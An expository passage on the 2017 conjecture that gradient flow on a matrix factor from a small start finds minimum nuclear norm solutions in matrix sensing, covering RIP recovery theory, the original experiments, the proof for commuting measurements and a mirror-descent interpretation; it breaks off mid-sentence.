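# The conjecture that gradient descent from a small start finds minimum nuclear norm solutions in matrix sensing

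## Matrix sensing, the nuclear norm and gradient descent on a factor

Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering an unknown matrix from a small number of linear measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (Candès and Plan, 2010) gives the example of quantum state tomography, where the unknown is a square matrix representing a quantum state, and a physicist can measure its inner products with chosen observables. The size of the matrix grows exponentially with the number of particles, so measuring everything soon becomes impractical. Fewer measurements can suffice when the state is pure or nearly pure, because its matrix then has low rank, at least approximately.

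The problem also arises in machine learning theory. Models with more parameters than data can fit their training data perfectly in many ways, yet gradient descent often ends at a fit that also predicts new data well. Implicit regularisation is a preference among perfect fits that comes from the training algorithm rather than from a term in the loss. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied it for matrices written as a product of factors, which amount to two-layer neural networks without nonlinearities. They conjectured that gradient descent on the factor, started close to zero and run with tiny steps, ends at the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

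### Measurements and unknowns

Let X⋆ be the unknown symmetric n-by-n matrix. Measurement i uses a known symmetric matrix Aᵢ and returns yᵢ = trace(AᵢX⋆), the sum of the entrywise products of Aᵢ and X⋆. The linear measurement operator 𝒜 maps a matrix X to the vector of the m numbers trace(AᵢX). Its adjoint 𝒜∗ maps a vector s to the matrix 𝒜∗(s) = s₁A₁ + … + sₘAₘ.

A small example shows the difficulty. Let X⋆ have rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Let A₁ have a 1 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let A₂ have ½ in both off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal. The data are y₁ = 4 and y₂ = 2. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix has three unknowns, and the data determine two of them. The lower right entry c can take any value, and the matrix will still fit the data exactly.

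In general, a symmetric n-by-n matrix has n(n+1)/2 unknowns. A 20-by-20 one has 210, so 60 independent measurements leave a 150-dimensional family of exact fits, and the choice among them has to depend on something besides the data.

The classical choice is rank, the number of non-zero singular values. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Candès and Plan count k(n₁ + n₂ − k) degrees of freedom in an n₁-by-n₂ matrix of rank k, so a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 2 has 76, compared with 400 for an unrestricted matrix of that size. They also show that for any set of fewer measurements than this count, some pair of different matrices of rank at most k produces the same data.

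Most of the theory below concerns positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices, which are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. These are exactly the matrices of the form UUᵀ. In the small example, X is PSD only when c ≥ 1 and has rank one only when c = 1, so X⋆ is the unique fit of lowest rank.

### The nuclear norm in place of rank

Finding the lowest-rank fit is NP-hard in general. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) point out in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* that, for diagonal matrices, the problem becomes finding the vector with the fewest non-zero entries that solves a linear system. The usual remedy for vectors is to minimise the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. The matrix counterpart of this sum is the nuclear norm ‖X‖∗, the sum of the singular values, which equals the trace when X is PSD.

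The nuclear norm is convex, so every local minimum is global, and standard semidefinite programming can minimise it. A matrix of rank k has k nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum, so the nuclear norm never exceeds the rank on the set of matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1. Recht and colleagues quote the stronger fact that the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of rank on that set, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank there.

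The Frobenius norm ‖X‖_F, the square root of the sum of squared entries, behaves quite differently. It also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values. Compare a matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0 to one with eigenvalues 1 and 1. Both have nuclear norm 2, but the Frobenius norm falls from 2 to about 1.41 when the same total is spread over two directions. Minimising it therefore tends to spread a solution out, which is the wrong tendency if the truth has low rank. The small example shows both effects:

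| Lower right entry c | Rank | PSD? | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no | 4.90 | 5.66 |
| 1 (the truth) | 1 | yes | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 2 | yes | 6.32 | 8.00 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at c = 0 and the nuclear norm is smallest at c = 1, over all values of c. In this example, minimizing the nuclear norm recovers X⋆ even without a PSD constraint.

The nuclear norm of X = UUᵀ is the sum of the squared entries of U, since ‖X‖∗ = trace(UUᵀ) = ‖U‖_F². *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (Zhang, 2026) uses the corresponding identity for rectangular matrices: ‖X‖∗ is the smallest value of (‖L‖_F² + ‖R‖_F²)/2 over all ways of writing X = LRᵀ. Explicitly penalizing the squared Frobenius norms of the factors therefore amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm. This makes the 2017 conjecture somewhat plausible,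 since a factor that starts tiny might be expected to end up no larger than it must. But it doesn't prove the conjecture, because the loss is not convex in U and nothing so far rules out a path that ends at a larger factor than necessary.

### When the least nuclear norm solution is the right one

The nuclear norm does not always find the truth. The standard sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property (RIP). The operator 𝒜 has this property at order k with constant δ if

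(1 − δ)‖Z‖_F² ≤ ‖𝒜(Z)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖_F² for every matrix Z of rank at most k.

When there are far fewer measurements than matrix entries, 𝒜 maps some non-zero matrices to zero. RIP ensures that none of these has low rank. Let r⋆ be the rank of X⋆. The difference of two matrices of rank at most r⋆ has rank at most 2r⋆, so if RIP holds at order 2r⋆ with any δ below 1, two different matrices of rank at most r⋆ cannot give the same data. X⋆ is therefore the only matrix of rank at most r⋆ that fits the data.

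That makes the answer unique but does not give a way to compute it. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo proved that if the order-5r⋆ constant is below 1/10, the fit of least nuclear norm, which can be computed, is exactly X⋆. They define the constant with unsquared norms; in the squared form above, a constant below 0.19 is enough. Their proof has four steps.

1. Let X̂ be the least nuclear norm fit and R = X̂ − X⋆ the error. Split R into R₀, of rank at most 2r⋆, and a remainder R_c whose row and column spaces are orthogonal to those of X⋆.
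2. Nuclear norms add across orthogonal row and column spaces, so ‖X⋆ + R_c‖∗ = ‖X⋆‖∗ + ‖R_c‖∗. Since X̂ has nuclear norm no larger than X⋆ does, the triangle inequality gives ‖R_c‖∗ ≤ ‖R₀‖∗. The high-rank part of the error cannot outweigh the low-rank part.
3. Cut R_c into pieces R₁, R₂, … of rank at most 3r⋆, with the largest singular values first. The Frobenius norms of all the pieces after R₁ add up to at most √(2/3)·‖R₀‖_F.
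4. Both X̂ and X⋆ fit the data, so 𝒜(R) = 0. But R₀ + R₁ has rank at most 5r⋆, and with a constant of 1/10 its measurements have length at least 0.9‖R₀‖_F. The remaining pieces can cancel at most 1.1 × 0.8165 ≈ 0.898 times ‖R₀‖_F. That is not quite enough, so R₀ = 0, and by step 2 the rest of R is zero too.

The last step leaves little margin, and others have since improved the constant a great deal. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, proved that a squared-norm constant below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 at order 2r⋆ suffices, and that no larger threshold works for all ranks. Nuclear norm minimisation therefore works even with fairly crude measurements, so it is a demanding benchmark for other methods.

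Checking whether a given operator has the restricted isometry property (RIP) is NP-hard, as Chen and Chi (2018) note in *Harnessing Structures in Big Data via Guaranteed Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, so the theory relies on random operators. Suppose the entries of the measurement matrices are independent Gaussians, scaled so that ‖𝒜(Z)‖² equals ‖Z‖_F² on average. Then RIP of order k with constant δ holds with high probability once m exceeds a constant times nk/δ², as stated by Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) in *Compressive Sensing*. Recht and colleagues had needed an extra logarithmic factor, which Candès and Plan removed. The dependence on n and k cannot be improved, because the matrices that are zero outside their first k rows have rank at most k and form a space of dimension nk, so fewer than nk measurements must send a nonzero one to zero.

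A theorem that holds for some fixed δ needs about nr⋆ measurements, but because of the δ² in the denominator, one that requires δ to shrink like 1/√r⋆ needs about nr⋆².

Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement is a single entry of the matrix. For example, a recommendation service knows some of its customers' ratings and needs to predict the rest. RIP fails here. In the small example, the matrix with a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one and Frobenius norm 1, yet both measurements of it are zero. If it were the true matrix, the fit with the least nuclear norm would be the zero matrix. Theorems on completion therefore assume that the unknown matrix is incoherent, which means roughly that its row and column spaces do not line up with a few coordinates. Under conditions of this kind, Candès and Recht (2008) proved in *Exact Matrix Completion via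 Convex Optimization* that nuclear norm minimisation recovers most matrices of low rank r⋆ from about n^1.2·r⋆·log n random entries. *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) reduced this to order nr⋆·log² n for matrices with bounded incoherence.

### Descent on X and descent on U

Convex programming minimises the nuclear norm because someone asks it to. Gradient descent on a plain squared error receives no such instruction. Write r = 𝒜(X) − y for the residual, the vector of misfits. One can apply gradient descent to the matrix itself, or to a factor U with X = UUᵀ:

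F(X) = ½‖𝒜(X) − y‖², with gradient 𝒜∗(r)

f(U) = ¼‖𝒜(UUᵀ) − y‖², with gradient 𝒜∗(r)U

The fraction ¼ follows *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2022). Gunasekar and colleagues omit the fractions and drop the resulting constants, which only rescales time. Throughout this section U is n-by-n, which puts no limit on the rank of X, so both losses allow the same PSD fits.

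In the limit of infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, a differential equation in which the variable moves along minus the gradient. Descent on X gives

dX/dt = −𝒜∗(r).

Descent on the factor gives dU/dt = −𝒜∗(r)U. By the product rule, dX/dt = (dU/dt)Uᵀ + U(dU/dt)ᵀ, and substituting yields

dX/dt = −𝒜∗(r)X − X𝒜∗(r).

The last equation does not contain U, so two factors that start with the same product UUᵀ trace the same path in X. We can therefore speak of the factored flow on X.

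Because of the extra X on the right-hand side, X changes quickly in directions where it is already large and hardly at all where it is small. Let v be a unit eigenvector of X with eigenvalue λ. Under descent on X, the size of X in direction v changes at the rate −vᵀ𝒜∗(r)v. Under the factored flow, the rate is −2λ·vᵀ𝒜∗(r)v, which is proportional to the current size λ and is zero when λ = 0. The extra X also prevents the rank of X from rising along the path, so a start meant to reach every possible fit must have full rank.

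To see how strong the effect is, suppose that 𝒜 measures every entry and that X⋆ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Start the factor at U₀ = αI with α = 0.001, so X₀ = 10⁻⁶I. Each diagonal entry x with target x⋆ then follows the logistic equation dx/dt = 2(x⋆ − x)x. The entry with target 4 reaches half its final value at time 1.90, when the other entry is still about 0.00004. The other entry reaches half its final value only at time 6.91. Under gradient descent on X itself, both entries reach half their final values at time 0.69.

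The gradient 𝒜∗(r)U vanishes at U = 0 for any data, so the factored flow never leaves zero if it starts there. But zero is not a minimum unless all the data are zero. For small U the loss is approximately ¼‖y‖² − ½·trace(Uᵀ𝒜∗(y)U). When the data are not all zero, the inner product of 𝒜∗(y) with X⋆ is ‖y‖² > 0. Since X⋆ is PSD, some direction v has vᵀ𝒜∗(y)v > 0, and moving U slightly from zero in that direction lowers the loss.

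Gradient flow that starts near zero must therefore escape before it can fit the measurements. While X is tiny, r is close to −y and the flow is nearly linear, dU/dt ≈ 𝒜∗(y)U. This amplifies U most along the leading eigenvectors of 𝒜∗(y), the matrix that spectral initialisation also uses. Growth is exponential, so the escape is slow but not prohibitively slow. In the diagonal example, cutting α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ increases the two halfway times from 1.90 and 6.91 to 3.63 and 13.8.

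### Where descent on X ends

For descent on X itself the choice among perfect fits has a complete answer, which Gunasekar and colleagues use as a warm-up. The gradient 𝒜∗(r) is always a combination of the measurement matrices A₁, …, Aₘ. Starting from X = 0, the path can never leave the subspace of matrices of the form 𝒜∗(s). Suppose it converges to a perfect fit X̂ = 𝒜∗(s), and let Z be any other perfect fit. Then 𝒜(Z − X̂) = 0, and so

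⟨X̂, Z − X̂⟩ = ⟨𝒜∗(s), Z − X̂⟩ = ⟨s, 𝒜(Z − X̂)⟩ = 0,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The two pieces are orthogonal, and Pythagoras gives ‖Z‖_F² = ‖X̂‖_F² + ‖Z − X̂‖_F². Every other fit has a larger Frobenius norm. Descent on X from zero thus ends at the least Frobenius norm solution, although no norm appears anywhere in the loss.

This also holds with finite steps. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (Josz, 2026) states the result for least squares in general, with loss |Ax − b|² and any constant step size below 1/(2σ₁²), where σ₁ is the largest singular value of A. It also gives the limit from other starting points, which is the least-norm solution plus the projection of the starting point onto the null space of A.

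In the 2-by-2 example, the unseen part is the lower right entry. Descent on X never changes this entry, whatever its starting value. If it starts at 0, descent returns the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 0), which has rank two and a negative eigenvalue. In matrix completion generally, the implicit regularisation of descent on X from zero is known exactly, but it is useless for prediction because it fills every missing entry with a zero.

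The argument barely uses the residual, since any rule for choosing the steps would do, provided that each step is a combination of the Aᵢ and the path ends at a perfect fit. It relies on a fixed subspace where the optimality condition for the Frobenius norm holds automatically. The factored flow has no such subspace, because it moves along combinations of AᵢX + XAᵢ, and those directions change with X.

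## The 2017 conjecture and the experiments behind it

Gunasekar and colleagues had no fixed subspace to use in analysing the factored flow, so they ran it on many problems and compared the end points with the nuclear norm minimiser. They conjectured that the flow finds the minimum nuclear norm solution when it starts small enough, but they could prove this only for measurement matrices that commute.

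Take a full-rank PSD matrix X_init and start the flow at X₀ = α²X_init, which amounts to multiplying the factor U₀ by α. (In the 2017 paper α multiplies X₀ itself, so it equals the α² used here.) Let X_∞(α) be the limit of X as training time goes to infinity. They conjectured that for any full-rank X_init:

If X̂ = lim_{α→0} X_∞(α) exists and 𝒜(X̂) = y, then X̂ minimises ‖X‖∗ over all PSD matrices X with 𝒜(X) = y.

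### The conditions

The rank of X cannot increase along the path, so X must start at full rank, which requires U to have n columns.

The conjecture assumes that X_∞(α) converges to a limit as α shrinks to zero. In 2017, no one had ruled out that it could keep moving among different fits, and the conjecture does not cover problems where this happens.

The condition 𝒜(X̂) = y could fail because the flow gets stuck before it minimises the loss, or because no PSD matrix fits the data, for example when the data require a diagonal entry to be −1. The flow almost never gets stuck. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) proved in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* that when U is square and the loss is a smooth convex function of UUᵀ, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. A randomly started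 flow converges to a strict saddle with probability zero.

Several matrices can share the least nuclear norm, and the conjecture only requires X̂ to be one of them. Suppose the trace is the only measurement, so A₁ = I. The flow becomes dX/dt = −2rX, and X remains a multiple of X_init as its trace converges to the measured value. Every PSD matrix that fits the measurement has that trace and therefore the same nuclear norm. The conjecture holds here, but X̂ has full rank and depends on X_init, so a fit of least nuclear norm need not have low rank.

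### The order of the limits

Training first runs to convergence at a fixed α, and then α goes to zero. If the order were reversed, the result would always be the zero matrix, because at any fixed time a flow from a small enough start has barely moved. In the diagonal example with targets 4 and 1, the larger entry reaches 4.00 by time 5 if α = 10⁻³, but only about 0.0000002 if α = 10⁻¹².

The limit can be different again if training time grows with log(1/α). Li and colleagues' formula for the fully observed case shows that stopping the diagonal example at time ½·log(1/α) gives a limit with entries 4 and 0, because the flow has learned the first entry by then but not the second.

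A NIPS reviewer of the paper by Gunasekar and colleagues asked why the conjecture did not include the norm of the starting point, even though it mattered in the experiments. The norm does not appear because the conjecture takes the limit as α, the scale of the starting point, goes to zero.

The 2-by-2 example with data 4 and 2 shows how this works for measurements that do not commute. An exact fit X with lower right entry c has determinant 4c − 4, so c = 1 + det(X)/4. The PSD fit with the least nuclear norm is therefore the one with determinant zero. The flow starts at U₀ = αI.

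1. The determinant of X starts at α⁴. Its logarithm changes at the rate −2·trace(𝒜∗(r)), which is about 8 while X is tiny.
2. The leading eigenvalue of 𝒜∗(y) is 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24, so X escapes from zero after a time of about log(1/α)/4.24.
3. By then the determinant has grown only to the order of α^2.1, and it changes by no more than a bounded factor afterwards.

As α tends to zero, the determinant at the end of training therefore tends to zero, c tends to 1, and the flow's endpoint tends to X⋆. But X⋆ is also the fit of lowest rank, so this example cannot distinguish a preference for small nuclear norm from a preference for low rank. Some of the 2017 experiments have the same weakness.

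### What the conjecture leaves out

The conjecture puts no real condition on the measurements beyond linearity. It requires neither RIP nor incoherence, and X⋆ need not have low rank. Gunasekar and colleagues do not assume that reconstruction is possible "or even that there is anything to reconstruct". Results like those of Recht and colleagues separately address whether the least nuclear norm fit is a good one. If the conjecture were true, their theorem would immediately give a recovery guarantee. The generality also makes the conjecture easy to refute, since a single counterexample with any linear measurements and data would be enough.

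The conjecture carries over to rectangular matrices X = UVᵀ by a change of variables. Stacking U on top of V and multiplying the result by its transpose gives a PSD matrix with UUᵀ and VVᵀ in its diagonal blocks and X and Xᵀ in its off-diagonal blocks. A measurement of X is then a measurement of the off-diagonal blocks. The trace of the large matrix is ‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F², which for a given X is at least 2‖X‖∗, by the identity for rectangular matrices above. Minimising the nuclear norm of the large matrix therefore minimises the nuclear norm of X.

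Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the path of UVᵀ depends on the two factors and not only on their product, so the large matrix's start matters. Taken literally, the full-rank condition then requires each factor to have as many columns as X has rows and columns combined. Researchers usually use fewer. For example, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, use two square factors that both start at αI.

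### Planted 50-by-50 matrices

In their first experiments Gunasekar and colleagues picked a 50-by-50 PSD matrix X⋆, computed its measurements with random matrices, and ran gradient descent on U to convergence, without early stopping. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 unknowns. They tried three settings:

- X⋆ has rank r = 2, and there are m = 3nr = 300 measurements. Such a matrix has 99 degrees of freedom, so 300 measurements are plentiful.
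- The k-th eigenvalue of X⋆ decays like 1/k^1.5, again with 300 measurements. The nuclear norm is √2 times the Frobenius norm, the largest ratio that a rank-2 matrix can have.
- X⋆ has rank 2, but there are only m = nr/4 = 25 measurements, far too few to determine it.

They varied the number of columns of U up to 50. With the step size fixed at 10⁻³, they compared starts of norm ‖U₀‖_F = 10⁻⁴ and 1. They also ran the smaller start with a line search, which picks the best step length at each iteration, capped for stability. Each result is an average over three random starts.

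When the factor U had two or more columns, gradient descent fitted the data. With 300 measurements, a small start and small steps also reconstructed X⋆ well, even at 50 columns, where nothing limits the rank. Two comparison methods fitted the same data but reconstructed X⋆ badly. The first was gradient descent on X with a projection back onto the PSD matrices. The second, used when U had fewer than 50 columns, was gradient descent on U from a start built from the first method's solution.

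The comparison methods matter because the PSD constraint alone can sometimes determine the answer. Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev (2018) argue in *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* that for certain random positive definite measurement matrices, only one PSD matrix fits the data, so every algorithm that fits the data must find it. In the 2017 experiments, both a good and a bad PSD solution fit the data, so the algorithm must have made the difference.

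Gunasekar and colleagues then plotted the nuclear norms. With a starting norm of 10⁻⁴ and a step size of 10⁻³, the curve almost covers the line that marks the minimum. Other starting points and step sizes led to other solutions, so the conjecture is stated for the limit where both the starting norm and the step size go to zero.

The rank-2 runs with 300 measurements are weak evidence that gradient descent favours low nuclear norm in particular. When nuclear norm minimisation recovers X⋆, the fit with the least nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so an algorithm that favoured low rank would give the same plots. The runs with 25 measurements are a better test because the two fits can differ, and gradient descent showed a clear bias towards low nuclear norm there too.

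### Matrix completion and MovieLens

Gradient descent with finite steps only approximates gradient flow, so the team also approximated the flow in two other ways. One was a standard numerical solver for differential equations. The other multiplied X on both sides by the matrix exponential of −η𝒜∗(r), with η = 0.1. This update would follow the flow exactly if the residual r stayed constant during the step. All runs started with ‖U₀‖_F = 10⁻⁴.

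They applied these methods to Gaussian measurements and to two kinds of matrix completion, each with the same three combinations of X⋆ and m. The observed entries were drawn uniformly at random in one kind and from a power law in the other, which concentrated the sampling on some entries and violated the usual incoherence assumptions. The results mostly resembled the earlier ones, but in some panels the flow ended at a nuclear norm visibly above the minimum.

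They also used real data, the MovieLens 100k set, which has about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users and covers about 6% of the matrix. They held out ten ratings per user for testing, factored X as UVᵀ with 943 columns in each factor, and ran gradient descent from a start of norm 10⁻³ with step size 10⁻². It fitted the training ratings to an error below 10⁻².

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
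|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8391 | 0.2880 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8876 | 0.2631 |
| Gradient descent on X | 20912 | 1.000 |

Descent on the factors ended with a nuclear norm about 6% above the minimum, whereas descent on X ended at two and a half times the minimum. Filling every missing entry with zero should give a test error of 1.000, if the error is relative to the size of the held-out ratings.

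The second row fits the conjecture less well than it may seem to. Gradient descent did not reach the minimum nuclear norm, yet it predicted the held-out ratings better than the minimiser did. This single comparison is weak evidence, since Gunasekar and colleagues call the run a coarse approximation of the flow and give the test errors only as an illustration.

### The grid search

In their last experiment, Gunasekar and colleagues tried to cover all small problems of one type. A symmetric 3-by-3 matrix has six distinct entries, and there are 15 ways to observe four of them. For each of these 15 masks, they set the observed entries to every combination of ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which gave 10,000 settings per mask and 150,000 problems in all. They discarded the problems with no PSD completion and ran the differential equation solver on the rest, from random starts of norm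 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 1.

For the two smaller norms, most solutions had nearly minimal nuclear norm, and Gunasekar and colleagues judged the remaining deviations to be within numerical error. The pattern was weaker at norm 1. One conference reviewer found the numerical experiments thorough, while another called the 3-by-3 example "too basic".

The second reviewer had a point. If the ten values include −1 and 1, the smallest in absolute value is 1/9, so no two observed entries differ in size by more than a factor of nine. The grid therefore could not have contained the counterexample that Li and colleagues later used to refute the conjecture, a 4-by-4 completion problem with observed values such as 1 and 100.

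Gradient descent already behaves differently on general 3-by-3 matrices, which need not be symmetric. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) tested every pattern of observed entries, using two square factors and a small random start. They call a pattern connected if one can get from any observed entry to any other by moving between observed entries in the same row or column. For connected patterns, gradient descent found a fit of lowest rank, but in one example they examined closely, this fit did not have the least nuclear norm. For patterns made of separate, fully observed blocks, it reached the least nuclear norm, and Bai and colleagues proved this under the 2017 conjecture's assumptions about the limit. These results do not contradict the grid search, because stacking the factors turns a general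 3-by-3 problem into a 6-by-6 PSD problem.

### The gaps

Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that the visible gaps could mean that the start was not small enough, the solvers introduced numerical error, or the conjecture needed weakening. They argued that even if the conjecture did need weakening, the experiments strongly supported an approximate version of it for a wide range of problems.

Woodworth and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2017 paper, later gave a reason to take the first explanation seriously. They studied a simpler model that learns a vector. Each entry is the difference of two squared weights, and all weights start at α. As α goes to zero, gradient flow ends at the vector that fits the data with the smallest sum of absolute values. For positive α it minimises a slightly different function, which after rescaling equals that sum plus a correction of order 1/log(1/α²).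 The value of 1/log(1/α²) is 0.054 at α = 10⁻⁴ and halves when α is reduced to 10⁻⁸.

They also give a condition that guarantees a solution within a chosen percentage of the minimum. For 50 unknowns, a minimum of 1 and a tolerance of 5%, the condition is α ≤ e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to represent in double precision. The condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary, though they show that some problems require an exponentially small α. If matrix factorisation behaves similarly, a gap seen when starting from norm 10⁻⁴ is weak evidence against the conjecture, and experiments can hardly show whether the gap would close with smaller starts.

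Arora and colleagues interpreted the same plots differently. They noticed that the gaps appeared where there were too few measurements for reliable recovery, and suspected that gradient descent had found solutions with lower rank but higher nuclear norm. The 2017 plots do not show rank, so they cannot confirm or rule this out. Gunasekar and colleagues still believed that the conjecture held, "perhaps with some additional technical conditions or corrections".

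## The proof for commuting measurements

Gunasekar and colleagues proved their conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. This condition always holds when there is only one measurement, and that case is enough to show how the proof works.

### One measurement

Let A = diag(2, 1) and y = 2, and start at X₀ = 0.0001·I, so that α = 0.01. The off-diagonal entries start at zero and stay there. The flow for the two diagonal entries is

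dx₁/dt = −4r·x₁ and dx₂/dt = −2r·x₂, with r = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2.

The logarithm of x₁ always changes twice as fast as the logarithm of x₂. When x₁ has grown by a factor of 10,000, x₂ has grown only by a factor of 100. So x₂ = 0.01·√x₁ throughout, however r changes. The path ends where this curve meets the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2, at about diag(0.995, 0.010), with trace 1.005.

A unit of x₁ adds 2 to the measurement and a unit of x₂ adds only 1, but both add 1 to the trace, so the fit with the smallest trace is diag(1, 0), with trace 1. Gradient descent on X from zero stays on multiples of A and ends at diag(0.8, 0.4), with trace 1.2. Under the factored flow, the final x₂ is close to α when α is small, and the trace exceeds the minimum by about α/2. As α grows large, the endpoint instead approaches diag(0, 2), whose trace of 2 is the largest that any PSD fit can have.

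The same thing happens for any single A with positive y. The solution is Xₜ = exp(sA)·X₀·exp(sA), where s is minus the integral of r up to time t. When X₀ is tiny, s must become very large before X can fit the measurement, and by then the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalue dominate X. The least-trace fit lies along those eigenvectors, because they add the most to the measurement per unit of trace.

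### The closed form

With m measurements, s becomes a vector, minus the integral of the residual vector r. If the Aᵢ commute, the flow has the solution

Xₜ = exp(𝒜∗(s))·X₀·exp(𝒜∗(s)).

Differentiation confirms this. Since ds/dt = −r and the measurement matrices commute, the derivative of exp(𝒜∗(s)) is −𝒜∗(r)·exp(𝒜∗(s)), and the product rule gives back dX/dt = −𝒜∗(r)X − X𝒜∗(r).

Symmetric matrices that commute share an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors, and in that basis they are all diagonal. Let aₖ(s) be the k-th diagonal entry of 𝒜∗(s) and xₖ the k-th diagonal entry of X. From the start X₀ = α²I,

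xₖ = α²·exp(2aₖ(s)).

### The certificate

It remains to show that the limit X̂ has the least trace among PSD fits. This is a convex problem, and its optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) require X̂ to be a PSD fit and some vector ν to satisfy

𝒜∗(ν) ⪯ I and (I − 𝒜∗(ν))X̂ = 0.

The first condition means that no eigenvalue of 𝒜∗(ν) exceeds 1. Such a ν is a dual certificate. It proves that X̂ has the smallest trace of any PSD fit, because every PSD fit Z has trace(Z) ≥ trace(𝒜∗(ν)Z) = ν·y, with equality for Z = X̂. In the example, ν = ½ works, since ½A = diag(1, ½).

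The proof finds ν by dividing s by the logarithm of the start size.

1. Let β = log(1/α), let s be the value at the end of training, and set ν = s/β. Taking logarithms in the formula for xₖ gives aₖ(ν) = 1 + log(xₖ)/(2β).
2. If xₖ tends to a positive number as α goes to zero, log(xₖ) stays bounded while β grows without limit. So aₖ(ν) tends to 1.
3. If xₖ tends to zero, log(xₖ) is eventually negative, and aₖ(ν) is below 1.

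So in the limit, every eigenvalue of 𝒜∗(ν) is at most 1, and the eigenvalues are exactly 1 wherever X̂ is non-zero. In the example with α = 0.01, s ends at 2.301 and β is 4.605. This gives ν = 0.4997 and 𝒜∗(ν) = diag(0.9995, 0.4997), which is already close to the exact certificate.

Gunasekar and colleagues finish by taking the limit of 𝒜∗(ν), which assumes that ν settles down as α shrinks. One can avoid the assumption by comparing traces before taking the limit. Let Z be any PSD fit. Both Z and the endpoint X fit the data, so trace(𝒜∗(ν)Z) and trace(𝒜∗(ν)X) both equal ν·y. By steps 2 and 3 the largest eigenvalue of 𝒜∗(ν) is at most 1 + ε, with ε tending to zero. Therefore

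(1 + ε)·trace(Z) ≥ trace(X) + (1/2β)·Σ xₖ log xₖ.

The last term vanishes as β grows, which leaves trace(Z) ≥ trace(X̂).

The 2017 theorem covers only starts proportional to the identity, but the conjecture allows any full-rank X_init. When the measurements commute, the theorem's conclusion holds for these starts too. In the shared basis, the data and the trace depend only on the diagonal of X, and each diagonal entry obeys dxₖ/dt = −2aₖ(r)xₖ regardless of the off-diagonal entries. Changing X_init only multiplies the formula for xₖ by a fixed positive number, and the logarithm of that number divided by β goes to zero as the start shrinks.

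### What the proof does not use

However r is computed, the argument requires only that the path stay on the set of matrices exp(𝒜∗(s))·X₀·exp(𝒜∗(s)) and end at a matrix that fits the measurements. So the conclusion also holds if each infinitesimal step uses only some of the measurements, as in stochastic gradient descent, or if the loss uses certain other norms.

But the proof requires infinitesimal steps. Descent on X stays in a flat subspace whatever the step length, even with momentum. The corresponding set for the factored flow is curved, so a finite step leaves it. In the example, gradient descent with step size 0.1 first multiplies u₁ by about 1.4 and u₂ by about 1.2 per step. Since 1.2² = 1.44, which is more than 1.4, u₂ grows slightly faster relative to u₁ than it does under the flow. The run ends near diag(0.993, 0.014), with trace 1.007 instead of 1.005. The excess still vanishes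 as α shrinks, but roughly like α^0.92 instead of α.

Larger steps can also introduce a preference for low sharpness, which is the size of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports experiments in which the learning rate controlled the trade-off between low sharpness and a small parameter norm.

### The entropy at a finite start

From a start proportional to the identity, the closed form becomes simpler after taking a matrix logarithm:

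log Xₜ = log X₀ + 2𝒜∗(s).

So under the factored flow, log X stays in a fixed affine subspace, although X does not. Descent on X was easy to analyse because X itself stayed in such a subspace.

It also makes the flow a case of mirror descent, a method that takes the gradient step on ∇Φ(X) instead of X, for some strictly convex function Φ. If Φ(X) = trace(X log X − X), then ∇Φ(X) = log X, so mirror descent with infinitely small steps gives d(log X)/dt = −𝒜∗(r), which is the factored flow at half the speed.

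Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, used this connection to find what the flow minimises from any finite start. Their tool is the Bregman divergence

D(Z, X) = Φ(Z) − Φ(X) − ⟨∇Φ(X), Z − X⟩,

the gap at Z between Φ and its tangent plane at X. Let Z be any PSD fit and follow D(Z, Xₜ) along the factored flow. Its rate of change is 2⟨𝒜∗(r), Z − Xₜ⟩ = 2⟨r, y − 𝒜(Xₜ)⟩ = −2‖r‖², which is the same for every Z. All the fits therefore come closer by the same amount, and the flow ends at the one that was closest to begin with.

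The same calculation shows that the flow reaches a fit. The divergence cannot fall below zero, so ‖r‖² cannot stay bounded away from zero. The 2017 theorem had to assume that the limit fits the data, whereas Wu and Rebeschini assume only that some PSD fit exists.

Apart from a constant, the divergence of Z from the start α²I is

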